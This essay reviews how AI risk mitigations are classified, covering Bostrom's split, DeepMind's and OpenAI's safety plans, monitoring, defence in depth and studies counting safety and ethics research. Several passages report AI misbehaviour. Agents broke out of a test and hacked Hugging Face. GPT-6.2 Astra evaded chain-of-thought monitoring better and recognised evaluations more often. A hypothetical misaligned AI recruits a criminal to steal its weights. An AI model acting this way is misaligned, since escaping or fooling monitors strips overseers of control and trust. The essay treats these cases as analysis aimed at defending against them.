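The boundaries depend on which event counts as the initial harm. Detecting intruders in the grid's computers comes before the harm if that is the blackout, but it is a remedy if the harm is the break-in. Bernardi and colleagues accept that people can divide a chain of events in several equally valid ways, and recommend choosing one initial harm before sorting the responses.

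Their scheme is less helpful for telling a model that is unable to do something from one that is unwilling. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts as capability-modifying, although the model may still have the capability. The difference matters for their argument because they report that small teams with access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove some safeguards, while unlearning is harder to undo. When they discuss losing control to AI decision-makers, they list research on making AIs act as people wish among the defences, so work on motives appears on both sides of their main division.

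One of their remedies for that danger is to have government agencies remove harmful AIs from powerful positions, much as competition authorities act against companies. This assumes that the agencies can still do so. Remedies are therefore more reliable against a blackout than against an AI that can resist them.

### Multiplying the three layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction.

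Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 1% for attacks on power grids. The probability of extinction is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Cutting c by five percentage points, to 15%, lowers that probability by a quarter, while cutting g by the same amount, to 5%, halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times the same money could halve each probability. The cheapest improvements in any layer eventually run out, so a large enough budget should usually be split among all three.

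An exception is a layer that has almost no chance of working. A large asteroid impact would cause global damage almost immediately, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand or securing food for afterwards.

The advice also depends on wanting to prevent extinction in particular. A refuge that saves a few thousand people could halve e, but it would save almost none of the tens of millions who might die in a global catastrophe. Someone concerned with catastrophic risk more broadly would give prevention and response more weight than the formula does.

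Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "agency risk" for a danger in which someone, possibly an AI, deliberately tries to reach everybody and can anticipate plans for survival. If such an attacker raised e from 1% to 50% in the example, the probability of extinction would rise to one in 100. Their scheme takes account of motives when classifying dangers but not when classifying responses, since it counts both weakening an AI and giving it better motives as prevention.

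"Resilience" means different things in these schemes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use it for the last layer of defence, while Bernardi and colleagues use it for society's capacity to identify risks, choose adaptations and carry them out. A country with excellent planners and no refuges would be resilient in the second sense but might not be in the first.

### What organisations are advised to do

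*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and a Californian bill. It counts any action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk from AI, so its list extends well beyond catastrophic risk.

The researchers began with four documents and tried grouping the measures in several ways, such as by who acts or by which risk they address. The grouping that fit the most measures combined the stage in an AI system's life with whether a measure acts on the technology or on human behaviour. They then revised the categories to fit leftover items and tested them on a new document, repeating this three times.

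The researchers had hoped to leave much of the work to language models. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier version from July, reports that the models missed some measures, merged others and invented a few. People therefore checked every extraction and reviewed every classification a model proposed.

| Category | Mitigations | Largest group within it |
|---|---|---|
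| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | |

Most of Bostrom's eight methods would fall within the technical category, which contains only about an eighth of the taxonomy's measures. The taxonomy also includes much work that his list leaves out, such as protecting whistleblowers and reporting accidents. But Saeri and colleagues could not place "safety culture", because it describes a condition of an organisation and is hard to turn into a single action.

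The counts are a poor guide to importance. Two documents, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 measures. The total also depends on how finely each document divides its advice, so splitting data management into twenty instructions adds twenty measures, while "align the model" adds one. The researchers did not assess how well any measure works.

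Only nine measures, from five documents, concern model alignment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative highlighted this in July because it considers alignment fundamental to preventing catastrophes. The December paper leaves open whether such rarely mentioned measures are really neglected. The documents were mostly advice to organisations, and a company can more readily appoint a risk officer than solve an open research problem.

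The taxonomy partly preserves the distinction between inability and unwillingness. Model alignment covers methods that make an AI adhere to human values, while a separate group, model safety engineering, covers methods that constrain its behaviour. The distinction disappears in the larger categories, where a test of whether an AI is able to attack a power grid and a test of whether it is inclined to would both count as testing and auditing.

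Most of the 13 documents address organisations that develop or deploy the most capable AI systems, and Saeri and colleagues say that regulators, purchasers and users receive less attention. The taxonomy therefore extends beyond one AI more successfully than beyond one developer. It has a category for a company's incident response plan, but no obvious category for a hospital's generator or an agreement among ten factory owners.

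The December paper kept the four categories, the 23 groups within them and the July counts. In July the team had announced a systematic review that would lead to a revised taxonomy, but in December it still described such a review as future work. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) has since added categories based on what organisations did after real AI incidents, on the grounds that the original taxonomy rested only on published frameworks. Incidents are better evidence of what organisations do, but they mostly show responses to harms that have already happened, so they may reveal little about measures against an unprecedented catastrophe.

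## How do laboratories and international bodies divide the work now?

Saeri and colleagues collected advice that mostly addresses AI developers. Developers also have their own schemes, as do the expert groups that advise governments. Google DeepMind sorts dangers by who intends the harm, while OpenAI lists the safeguards a company should have before it continues training a model. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 is organized around the work of building and running a system. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists risks and responses separately. None of the four uses Bostrom's two categories as its main headings, but his distinction appears within them in various forms.

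### Risks sorted by intent

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. The plan covers AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the novel risks of superintelligence, Bostrom's subject, for future work.

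The plan groups the ways AI can cause harm into four areas:

- Misuse is when a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm that its developer does not want.
- Misalignment is when the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer does not want.
- A mistake is when the AI causes harm without realising it.
- A structural risk comes from the way people, organisations or AI systems interact, so that changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm.

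A blackout could fall into any of these areas. A hacker might order an AI to shut down a substation, or the AI might shut it down for its own reasons, knowing that its developer would object. It might overload a power line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. Or several companies' AIs might each draw power as their owners wish and together overload the grid. Shah and colleagues sort risks by intent because the remedies differ. For example, closing the hacker's account would not prevent an AI from overloading a power line by mistake.

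"Knowingly" is very broad here and includes a model with an "instinctive" bias and a model that training has convinced that a harmful action is good. Anyone classifying an incident therefore has to judge what the AI had learned, which may be hard to find out. This matters because the plan excludes mistakes. Shah and colleagues reason that ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for an AI's mistakes. They also exclude structural risks, which often require new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily create.

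The plan describes its areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, and the response would mainly use the defences against both misuse and misalignment. A more serious gap is that a company that used its own obedient AI to seize power would fit neither definition, because the plan defines both misuse and misalignment by what the developer wants. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* instead defines human misuse as applying AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values, which could cover the company itself.

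### Protection inside the model and around it

DeepMind concentrates on misuse and misalignment. For each of them it separates protections in the model from protections in the system around the model.

| | Against misuse | Against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Model level | Train the model to refuse harmful requests; remove dangerous abilities | Judge the model's work better, with help from AI; train it to behave well in new situations |
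| System level | Monitor users; give access only to vetted ones | Monitor the model; restrict what it can access |

The misalignment column is close to Bostrom's split. Developers try to train a model without bad goals, which is motivation selection. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider and limit what it can do. Bostrom would call this capability control, and Carlsmith would call it option control, because a restricted model keeps its skills.

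The misuse column doesn't follow the split between motive and capability. Teaching a model to refuse changes its inclinations and removing an ability changes its capabilities, but both are model-level protections. Vetting users changes neither and only keeps the model away from people likely to abuse it. The two levels classify protections by where they are, as Sotala and Yampolskiy's internal and external constraints did, and they match motive and capability only when the AI itself is the adversary.

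DeepMind also has protections outside this grid. Developers can prevent a model from being stolen, for instance by letting fewer people access its weights on their own. They can also use AI to repair software flaws in critical infrastructure quickly, so that an attacker who gets a dangerous model can do less with it. These repairs resemble the societal adaptation that Bernardi and colleagues recommend.

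### Two international schemes

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of an April 2025 conference of researchers from companies, universities and governments. It divides technical research into three areas. Assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. Development means trying to make systems trustworthy from the start, by specifying what a system should do, designing it accordingly and verifying the result. Control means monitoring a system and intervening when something goes wrong. The document is meant to guide research that even rivals have reason to share, much as the competitors Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

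Bostrom's categories don't match these headings. Development includes both shaping an AI's motives and building a system that never acquires a dangerous skill. Control includes restraining an AI that might resist, tracking AI across the wider economy, and helping society withstand failures. Assessment differs from both because finding a dangerous ability doesn't make an AI safer until somebody acts on the finding. Bostrom's tripwires combined the test with the action.

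The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, summarises evidence for governments but does not recommend particular policies. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as disruption to jobs. DeepMind's category of misuse roughly corresponds to malicious use, while its categories of misalignment and mistakes would both count as malfunctions. The report covers responses under separate headings, which include risk management by organisations, technical safeguards and the resilience of society.

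The report classes loss of control as a malfunction and traces it to capabilities and propensity together. It uses the classic split between the two to explain what makes an AI dangerous, but not to classify responses. This is sensible, because a government can accept that both are necessary for loss of control without having to decide which one a given safeguard acts on.

### A safety case for training

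A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a company might claim that its model cannot break into a well-defended network. The evidence might be that the model failed fifty simulated break-ins, and the argument would have to explain why those failures make a real break-in unlikely.

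OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most capable models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because an AI is harder to argue about rigorously than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers build an aircraft to a specification and can list its hazards in advance, but discover many of an AI's abilities only after training it.

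According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, developers would check the training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit them, and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. For containment, they would strengthen their sandboxes, the sealed computing environments where models train, by letting partly trained versions of the model attack them. Monitoring systems would detect misaligned actions as they happen, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run. Developers would also keep tamper-proof records of what the models did.

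OpenAI had explained the principle behind this division in August. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) summarises it, alignment makes harmful actions less likely, security limits what an AI can access or affect, and monitoring helps people detect trouble and respond. Alignment training closely resembles motivation selection, and containment resembles capability control.

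The fit is good partly because the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by staff or customers. A model in training has no customers who might misuse it, so the guidelines could focus on misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also covers deployment. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. Two safety cases for the same model can therefore rely on the same safeguard to different degrees.

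### Where monitoring belongs

OpenAI's scheme gives monitoring its own area, as the 2021 machine-learning agenda did. Monitoring changes an AI's motives or options only if the AI knows about it or somebody acts on what it reveals.

A monitor can serve either half of Bostrom's split, depending on how people use it. A monitor that pauses a training run is a tripwire, which Bostrom counted as capability control. Researchers who use a monitor's records to find and correct a bad training task are working on the AI's motives. A monitor that the AI knows about may also deter it, as a known tripwire would.

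Monitoring that depends on people may be too slow to prevent the first harmful act. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Its teams should then pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Up to an hour could pass before they stop the activity, so the automatic pause in the September guidelines is an improvement.

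Records can still be useful after an incident. In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an outside investigation. He wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering (Infobae, *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar*, 2026).

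### When obedience is the danger

As OpenAI's training guidelines use the terms, neither alignment nor containment deals with malicious users, and an obedient AI is also more useful to such users. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, regard this as a tradeoff. They think misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. They argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of misuse.

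Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment methods that do not increase the risk of misuse are possible in principle. For example, an AI could help a chemist with a medicine but decline to help with a nerve agent because it cares about the victims. DeepMind's definition of alignment also allows for such refusals, since it refers to the developer's intentions and the developer may intend the model to refuse some users. But then the public depends on the developer's intentions being good. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that preventing misuse of aligned AGI also seems to require robustness, methods for controlling AI and, especially, good governance.

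Bostrom's split is incomplete here because it has no category for checking who the user is, which may be the most useful thing to know for many kinds of misuse. For example, a question about a software flaw is routine if it comes from the engineer who maintains the software, but alarming if it comes from someone planning to attack it.

### How much protection do extra layers add?

All four schemes favour defence in depth, an approach that OpenAI takes from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power. The extra layers help less if they fail in the same situations.

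Suppose that three layers each fail in 10% of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of situations (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If the layers always fail in the same situations, all three fail together in 10% of them, and two of the layers add nothing. A company that tested each layer separately could measure every failure rate correctly and still not know how strong its overall protection was.

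Real layers probably fall in between. Suppose that a shared cause defeats all three layers in 2% of situations and that their other failures are independent. If each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, all three fail together in about 2.05% of situations, roughly twenty times as often as they would if fully independent. The table compares ways to lower that rate, assuming that the shared cause would also defeat any new layer.

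| Change | Situations in which every layer fails |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05% |
| Add a fourth layer like the others | 2.00% |
| Halve each layer's independent failures | 2.01% |
| Halve the frequency of the shared cause | 1.05% |

Once a shared cause accounts for most of the remaining risk, adding more layers of the same kind or improving the existing ones barely reduces that risk. The company would do better to look for the shared cause.

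In a 2025 paper, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examined how far seven alignment techniques share the same failure modes. They considered seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They point out that if every technique had the same failure modes, combining techniques would give no extra protection. For instance, one method might train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and another on ratings from a second AI that had learned to imitate those people. A model that was good at producing convincing but wrong answers might get high ratings from both the people and the second AI.

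This kind of analysis can identify overlaps that aren't apparent from a list of techniques, and it gives researchers a reason to value a mediocre technique if it fails under different conditions from the others. It doesn't supply the probabilities needed for a calculation like the one above. Dung and Mai study alignment techniques, so their work is most relevant to redundancy within what OpenAI calls alignment training. It leaves open whether alignment training, containment and monitoring fail together.

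### Causes that cross the layers

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gives one reason to expect some overlap between those layers too. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI's safety document, the model's chain of thought was substantially harder for people to monitor than those of earlier models. The loss was partial, because OpenAI also said, according to Bensinger, that Astra could not yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. But in November the corresponding document for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the newer model was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests. Even so, thezvi expects monitors that see both reasoning and actions to catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

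These results matter for the classification because they show that monitoring depends partly on the model being monitored. In its November post, OpenAI says that effective monitoring depends on "monitorability", meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Training shapes both that reasoning and the model's motives, so a single training run could produce a model that has worse aims and is harder to monitor.

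Developers know about this connection. Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor's findings as a training signal could teach a model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. OpenAI's September guidelines similarly advise keeping a model's reasoning hidden from the automated graders that score it. In both cases, trying to strengthen alignment could weaken monitoring, a risk that is not apparent when the two are simply listed side by side.

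Every layer of protection is harder to maintain as models become more capable. A more capable model may find weaknesses in a sandbox that its predecessors missed, and people have more difficulty judging its work during training. "Progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment," Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at the launch of Astra. DeepMind's plan relies on abilities not jumping suddenly when computing power and research effort increase gradually, so that developers can test their methods as they go. A sudden jump could make the protections inside the model and those around it inadequate at the same time.

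Tests can be another shared weakness, because developers use them to decide both whether a model is aligned and whether a sandbox will hold it. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the evidence for several layers may be too optimistic. Three separate arguments in the safety case might then all rest on the false assumption that the model behaves the same way outside tests.

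AI also does more of the protective work. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to soon perform most security work, including defence against other models, and that automated investigators already examine suspicious activity. If the models that guard, investigate and train share a flaw, it could affect all three jobs. This is not a documented failure, but a list organised by function will tend to miss this kind of risk.

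In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, running from physical hardware through training and behaviour to the governance of society. He focuses on how a change in one layer affects the others. Badly prepared training data, for example, could undermine even a sophisticated filter on a model's outputs, while a design that makes a model easier to interpret could help people train it well. Perrier wants to describe these effects with control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep systems such as aircraft stable. His worked example, which connects two layers with simple linear equations and random noise, illustrates the method but does not show that the equations describe a frontier model.

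### The reply from defenders of layers

OpenAI's case for defence in depth does not require its safeguards to fail completely independently. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that each safeguard has its own strengths and gaps, and that stacking them reduces the odds of a failure getting through. Stacking helps even in the example with a shared cause, where three layers cut failures from 10% to about 2%. Layers could in principle do better than independent ones if each was strong where the others were weak. OpenAI also says that it tests its safeguards both one at a time and end to end. End-to-end tests can reveal some combined failures that separate tests would miss.

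DeepMind's system-level protections are designed on the assumption that the model is misaligned, so they cannot rely on alignment training having worked. For misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend that the people who test the safeguards by attacking them be separate from the people who build them, to avoid shared blind spots. They would also give the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real criminal might put in far more effort than the testers can.

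These are good replies to the suggestion that layering is pointless, but they do not justify multiplying the layers' failure rates as though they were independent. A list of categories includes no warning against doing so. A safety case could include one by adding, alongside its sections on alignment, containment and monitoring, a section that lists each assumption shared by two or more of them and describes what would happen if that assumption were false.

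OpenAI's leaders have since proposed acting directly on one shared cause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, says that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want common standards limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grew. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Bostrom expected developers to rely on limits at first and eventually on good motives, but Altman and Brockman think good motives might not be enough without limits.

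The criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, since OpenAI finds that monitoring becomes harder as abilities grow. The company would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable and harder to monitor without a matching change in its perplexity, so OpenAI proposes to use other evaluations as well.

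## Do the categories hold up when researchers count and group real work?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind can define their own headings, but mapping a whole field is harder because the people who wrote the papers had no particular scheme in mind. Several teams have tried, some with hundreds of papers and some with tens of thousands. None set out to test Bostrom's split or its rivals, so the evidence is indirect, but it shows which labels overlap and how much a count depends on the definition used.

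### A map of one year's work

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety is an annual guide to who is working on what. *Methodology* explains how its team compiled the 2025 edition, which covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team collected over 3,000 links, including every preprint whose title or abstract contained "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "steerability", the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two online forums. A language model filtered the links and gave them provisional categories, but it made systematic omissions, so the team went through the filtered links again by hand. Between 700 and 800 ended up in the review.

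The review team sorted papers into about 70 research agendas. An agenda may be defined by a shared method, a shared aim or a group of people who work together, so the review does not divide the work by a single principle. A paper can appear under several agendas.

In 2024 the main division was between "control" and "understanding". In 2025 the team replaced it with "black-box" and "white-box". Black-box work studies or changes a model's behaviour without examining its internal workings, and white-box work examines them. The team briefly explains that the field had shifted and that the agendas now depend more on the type of solution and less on charismatic leaders.

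The new division groups methods by a researcher's access to the model, whereas Bostrom's groups them by what they change. The review's black-box safety category therefore includes both removing dangerous knowledge from a model, which limits what it can do, and training it to be honest, which shapes what it is inclined to do. The division is also inconsistent on its own terms, because methods that steer a model by altering its internal representations appear under black-box safety, while very similar ones appear under white-box safety.

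The team also tried to have an AI build a new taxonomy from the papers, but reports that the results "weren't very good" without describing what was wrong with them. The field may have no natural groups, or the software may have been poor or found groups that experts didn't expect. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the field.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) had more success with a narrower subject. It covers 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. Software grouped the abstracts into ten clusters, most of which broadly matched labels that people had assigned by hand. Some of the mismatches arose because the two approaches picked out different features of a paper, such as its method and its aim. For example, a paper that uses human ratings to make a chatbot less sexist could correctly be grouped with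 papers on human ratings or with papers on sexism.

The most common label in their collection was "underspecified", which annotators used when an abstract did not make clear what behaviour the researchers wanted from the system. A scheme that sorts papers by aim cannot classify these, however well defined its categories are.

In 2025, Ben Plaut, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, sorted technical safety research into 31 topics in eight groups. Containment is a separate topic, which it was not in the 2021 machine-learning agenda, and is grouped with benchmarks, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) and monitoring. Plaut calls the list a rough attempt, probably biased towards the areas he knows best, and acknowledges that its areas overlap. For example, the problem of a model's goals failing to carry over to new situations could go under failures caused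 by strong optimisation or under changes in the data a model receives.

Plaut groups unlearning with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The Shallow Review puts it under black-box safety, while noting that it mixes black-box methods with work on a model's internals, and the 2021 agenda classed the removal of dangerous abilities as monitoring. These differences hardly matter to a student looking for papers on unlearning, but a funder who wants to know whether monitoring is neglected will get different answers from different schemes.

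Plaut's last group contains fairness and effects on society, which he covers only briefly because people associate them less with the word "safety". Other researchers have tried to find out how much this boundary around "safety" matters.

### Where does safety end?

Roytburg and Miller used their search of twelve conferences to study how separately safety and ethics researchers work. They began with 102,329 papers and kept those that matched at least one safety or ethics keyword. When they tested this filter on papers they had labelled by hand, it wrongly accepted 41% of the irrelevant papers as safety and 56% as ethics, so they had a language model check every match. That left 6,442 papers. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They then labelled each author based on that author's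 papers.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors with the same label. But part of this result follows from how they labelled authors. If two people have written three papers together and nothing else, they must get the same label because they have the same papers, so their collaboration is bound to count as one within a single field. The result differed significantly from networks in which Roytburg and Miller had shuffled the labels at random. But shuffling doesn't remove the problem, because it breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they wrote together. The 83.1% figure is therefore a poor measure of how separate the two communities are, though they may well be very separate.

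They also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was 86.4% with shuffled labels, so nearly all of that concentration seems to come from the shape of the co-authorship network, in which some people have many more co-authors than others. And 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed camps.

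Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, applied a narrower definition of safety to a much larger collection, 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers into four classes by title and abstract. Safety covered work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Ethics covered harms to people and groups. Reliability covered topics such as the robustness of narrower systems, and everything else was classed as general machine learning.

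Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in the new collection and compared the labels.

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics in Silva and Oduro's scheme | Safety | Reliability | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

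The two studies largely agree on what counts as ethics, but barely a quarter of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers count as safety in Silva and Oduro's scheme. Roytburg and Miller define safety broadly, following the 2021 machine-learning agenda, and include work on robustness and uncertainty. Silva and Oduro put most of that work under reliability. So two researchers' claims about "AI safety research" can seem to conflict when they are largely about different papers.

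By Silva and Oduro's definition, safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. A definition that included robustness would probably show a less dramatic rise, because resistance to attackers was already among the most popular topics at leading conferences by 2021.

### A result built into a definition

Silva and Oduro are unusually open about how definitions can produce findings. They ask whether safety researchers address harm to Black people, but their rules classify work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper studies bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. A paper showing that a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in African American English would therefore normally count as ethics. If someone then counted the papers and concluded that research on race belongs to ethics and not to safety, that conclusion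 would follow largely from the rules. Silva and Oduro accept that this finding is "partly true by construction" and do not rest their argument on it.

Instead, they offer three measures meant to be independent of the label. The first is how often safety papers mention race. Only 8 of 2,182 did, and none named Black communities. But this measure isn't really independent, because the rules had already moved most papers on racial bias out of the safety class. The other two are better, because their results would still be striking if the labels were swapped. Among 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published just 2.5% of all the papers.

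The boundary between ethics and safety also has practical consequences. Silva and Oduro cite papers, presented as ethics papers, which found that toxic-language filters, hate-speech detectors and alignment training had harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. A developer that looked for its safeguards' side effects only in work labelled "safety" could miss these harms.

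### Two lists of remedies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, chose ethics and safety papers by source rather than by topic, so the same subject could appear in both groups. Their 1,775 ethics papers are everything that two ethics conferences had published since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they collected 1,780 safety papers by adding work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers.

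Researchers drew up a list of mitigation strategies for each field, AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics list has 79 narrow categories in nine groups, and the safety list has 70 in eight. One researcher then labelled every paper twice, once with the list from its own field and once with the two lists combined. The lists often overlap, most strikingly on learning what people value, a central part of motivation selection. They also overlap on preventing misuse, auditing, and explaining how models reach their decisions. Only the ethics papers included methods for involving affected people in design, and only the safety papers included monitoring a model's written reasoning.

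Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had trouble keeping to their own boundary between AI safety and AI ethics. They name unlearning as a method exclusive to safety, but a few pages later they describe it as a focus of both fields and cite a paper from an ethics conference. Both fields also use autoencoders, a kind of neural network that compresses data. Ethics researchers use them to study bias in a model's representations, and safety researchers use them to look for concepts that people can understand. This work would fall into one category if it were grouped by technique, but into two if it were grouped by aim.

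Because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose papers by origin, their ethics collection leaves out general machine-learning and language conferences, where about two-thirds of ethics papers appear by Silva and Oduro's definition. Almost half of the ethics papers at two of the largest of these conferences concern privacy, while specialist conferences publish a larger share on governance and public participation. Some of the difference between the two lists may therefore come from which conferences were included.

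They also used a language model to score how each paper treated the other field, and found that 95.4% did not seriously engage with it. Only 59 papers both took on the other field's arguments and combined the two fields' concerns. None of those 59 dealt with resistance to attack, compared with about a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field. Most of the joint work was about values and governance. They identify a gap in research on how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other, which neither list would reveal on its own.

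### Do different people assign the same labels?

If two careful people would file the same paper differently, a total for each category doesn't mean much. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each accept 80% of papers. If they chose at random, they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If they actually agree on 92.5% of papers, kappa is (0.925 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

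| Study | Decision | Who made it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dönmez and Falenska | Is the paper about alignment? | Three people, compared in pairs | κ from 0.42 to 0.79, then 0.66 to 0.96 in a second round |
| Roytburg and Miller | Does the paper belong in the study? | Two people | 111 of 120 decisions |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | How far does the paper engage with the other field? | The researchers and a language model | κ of 0.48, later 0.68 |
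| Silva and Oduro | Is the paper ethics or safety, or neither? | Two language models | κ of 0.89 |
| Silva and Oduro | Is that concern central to the paper? | Two language models | κ of 0.46 |
| Silva and Oduro | Which group of topics does it belong to? | Two language models | κ of 0.83 |

Some of these figures make the studies look more reliable than they are. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925, but 111 out of 120 is exactly 92.5%, so they seem to have reported plain agreement, and the true kappa must be lower. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's agreement with their model rose to 0.68 only after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figure doesn't compare independent judgements. One person assigned their labels for mitigation strategies, and nobody checked them. The Shallow Review team asked 10 friends and then 50 researchers to look over its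 draft, but it reports no measure of agreement.

In Dönmez and Falenska's first round, some pairs of annotators agreed only moderately about which papers concerned alignment, even though all the papers had already passed a keyword search and an automatic filter. The annotators eventually rejected 293 of the 790 papers. Agreement was higher in the second round, which suggests that people can learn to apply such a label consistently, though readers without practice may not.

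Silva and Oduro report agreement of 0.83 between two models, the only figure here for agreement about categories within safety. It is high, but both models worked from the same prompt of about 4,100 words, full of definitions and worked cases. One human coder settled the disagreements that mattered most to the findings and agreed with the study's labels in 96 of 131 cases. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this check leaves out papers on which both models made the same mistake, and that they did not measure agreement between people.

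Coders can also sort papers consistently under a misleading heading. All 398 papers in Silva and Oduro's "Capability Control & Unlearning" group are about alignment training. In Bostrom's terms, most alignment training is motivation selection rather than capability control. Even if two coders agreed on every paper, a reader who saw only the group totals would conclude that researchers were working hard on limiting what AI can do.

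None of the studies measured whether two people would put a paper on the same side of Bostrom's split, or tested whether one scheme leads to better decisions than another. Testing decisions would take a different kind of experiment, such as giving two panels of grant-makers the same proposals under different headings and tracking what the funded projects achieved. The panels would need headings that people apply consistently, but consistency alone wouldn't show that a scheme improves decisions.

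### What the totals depend on

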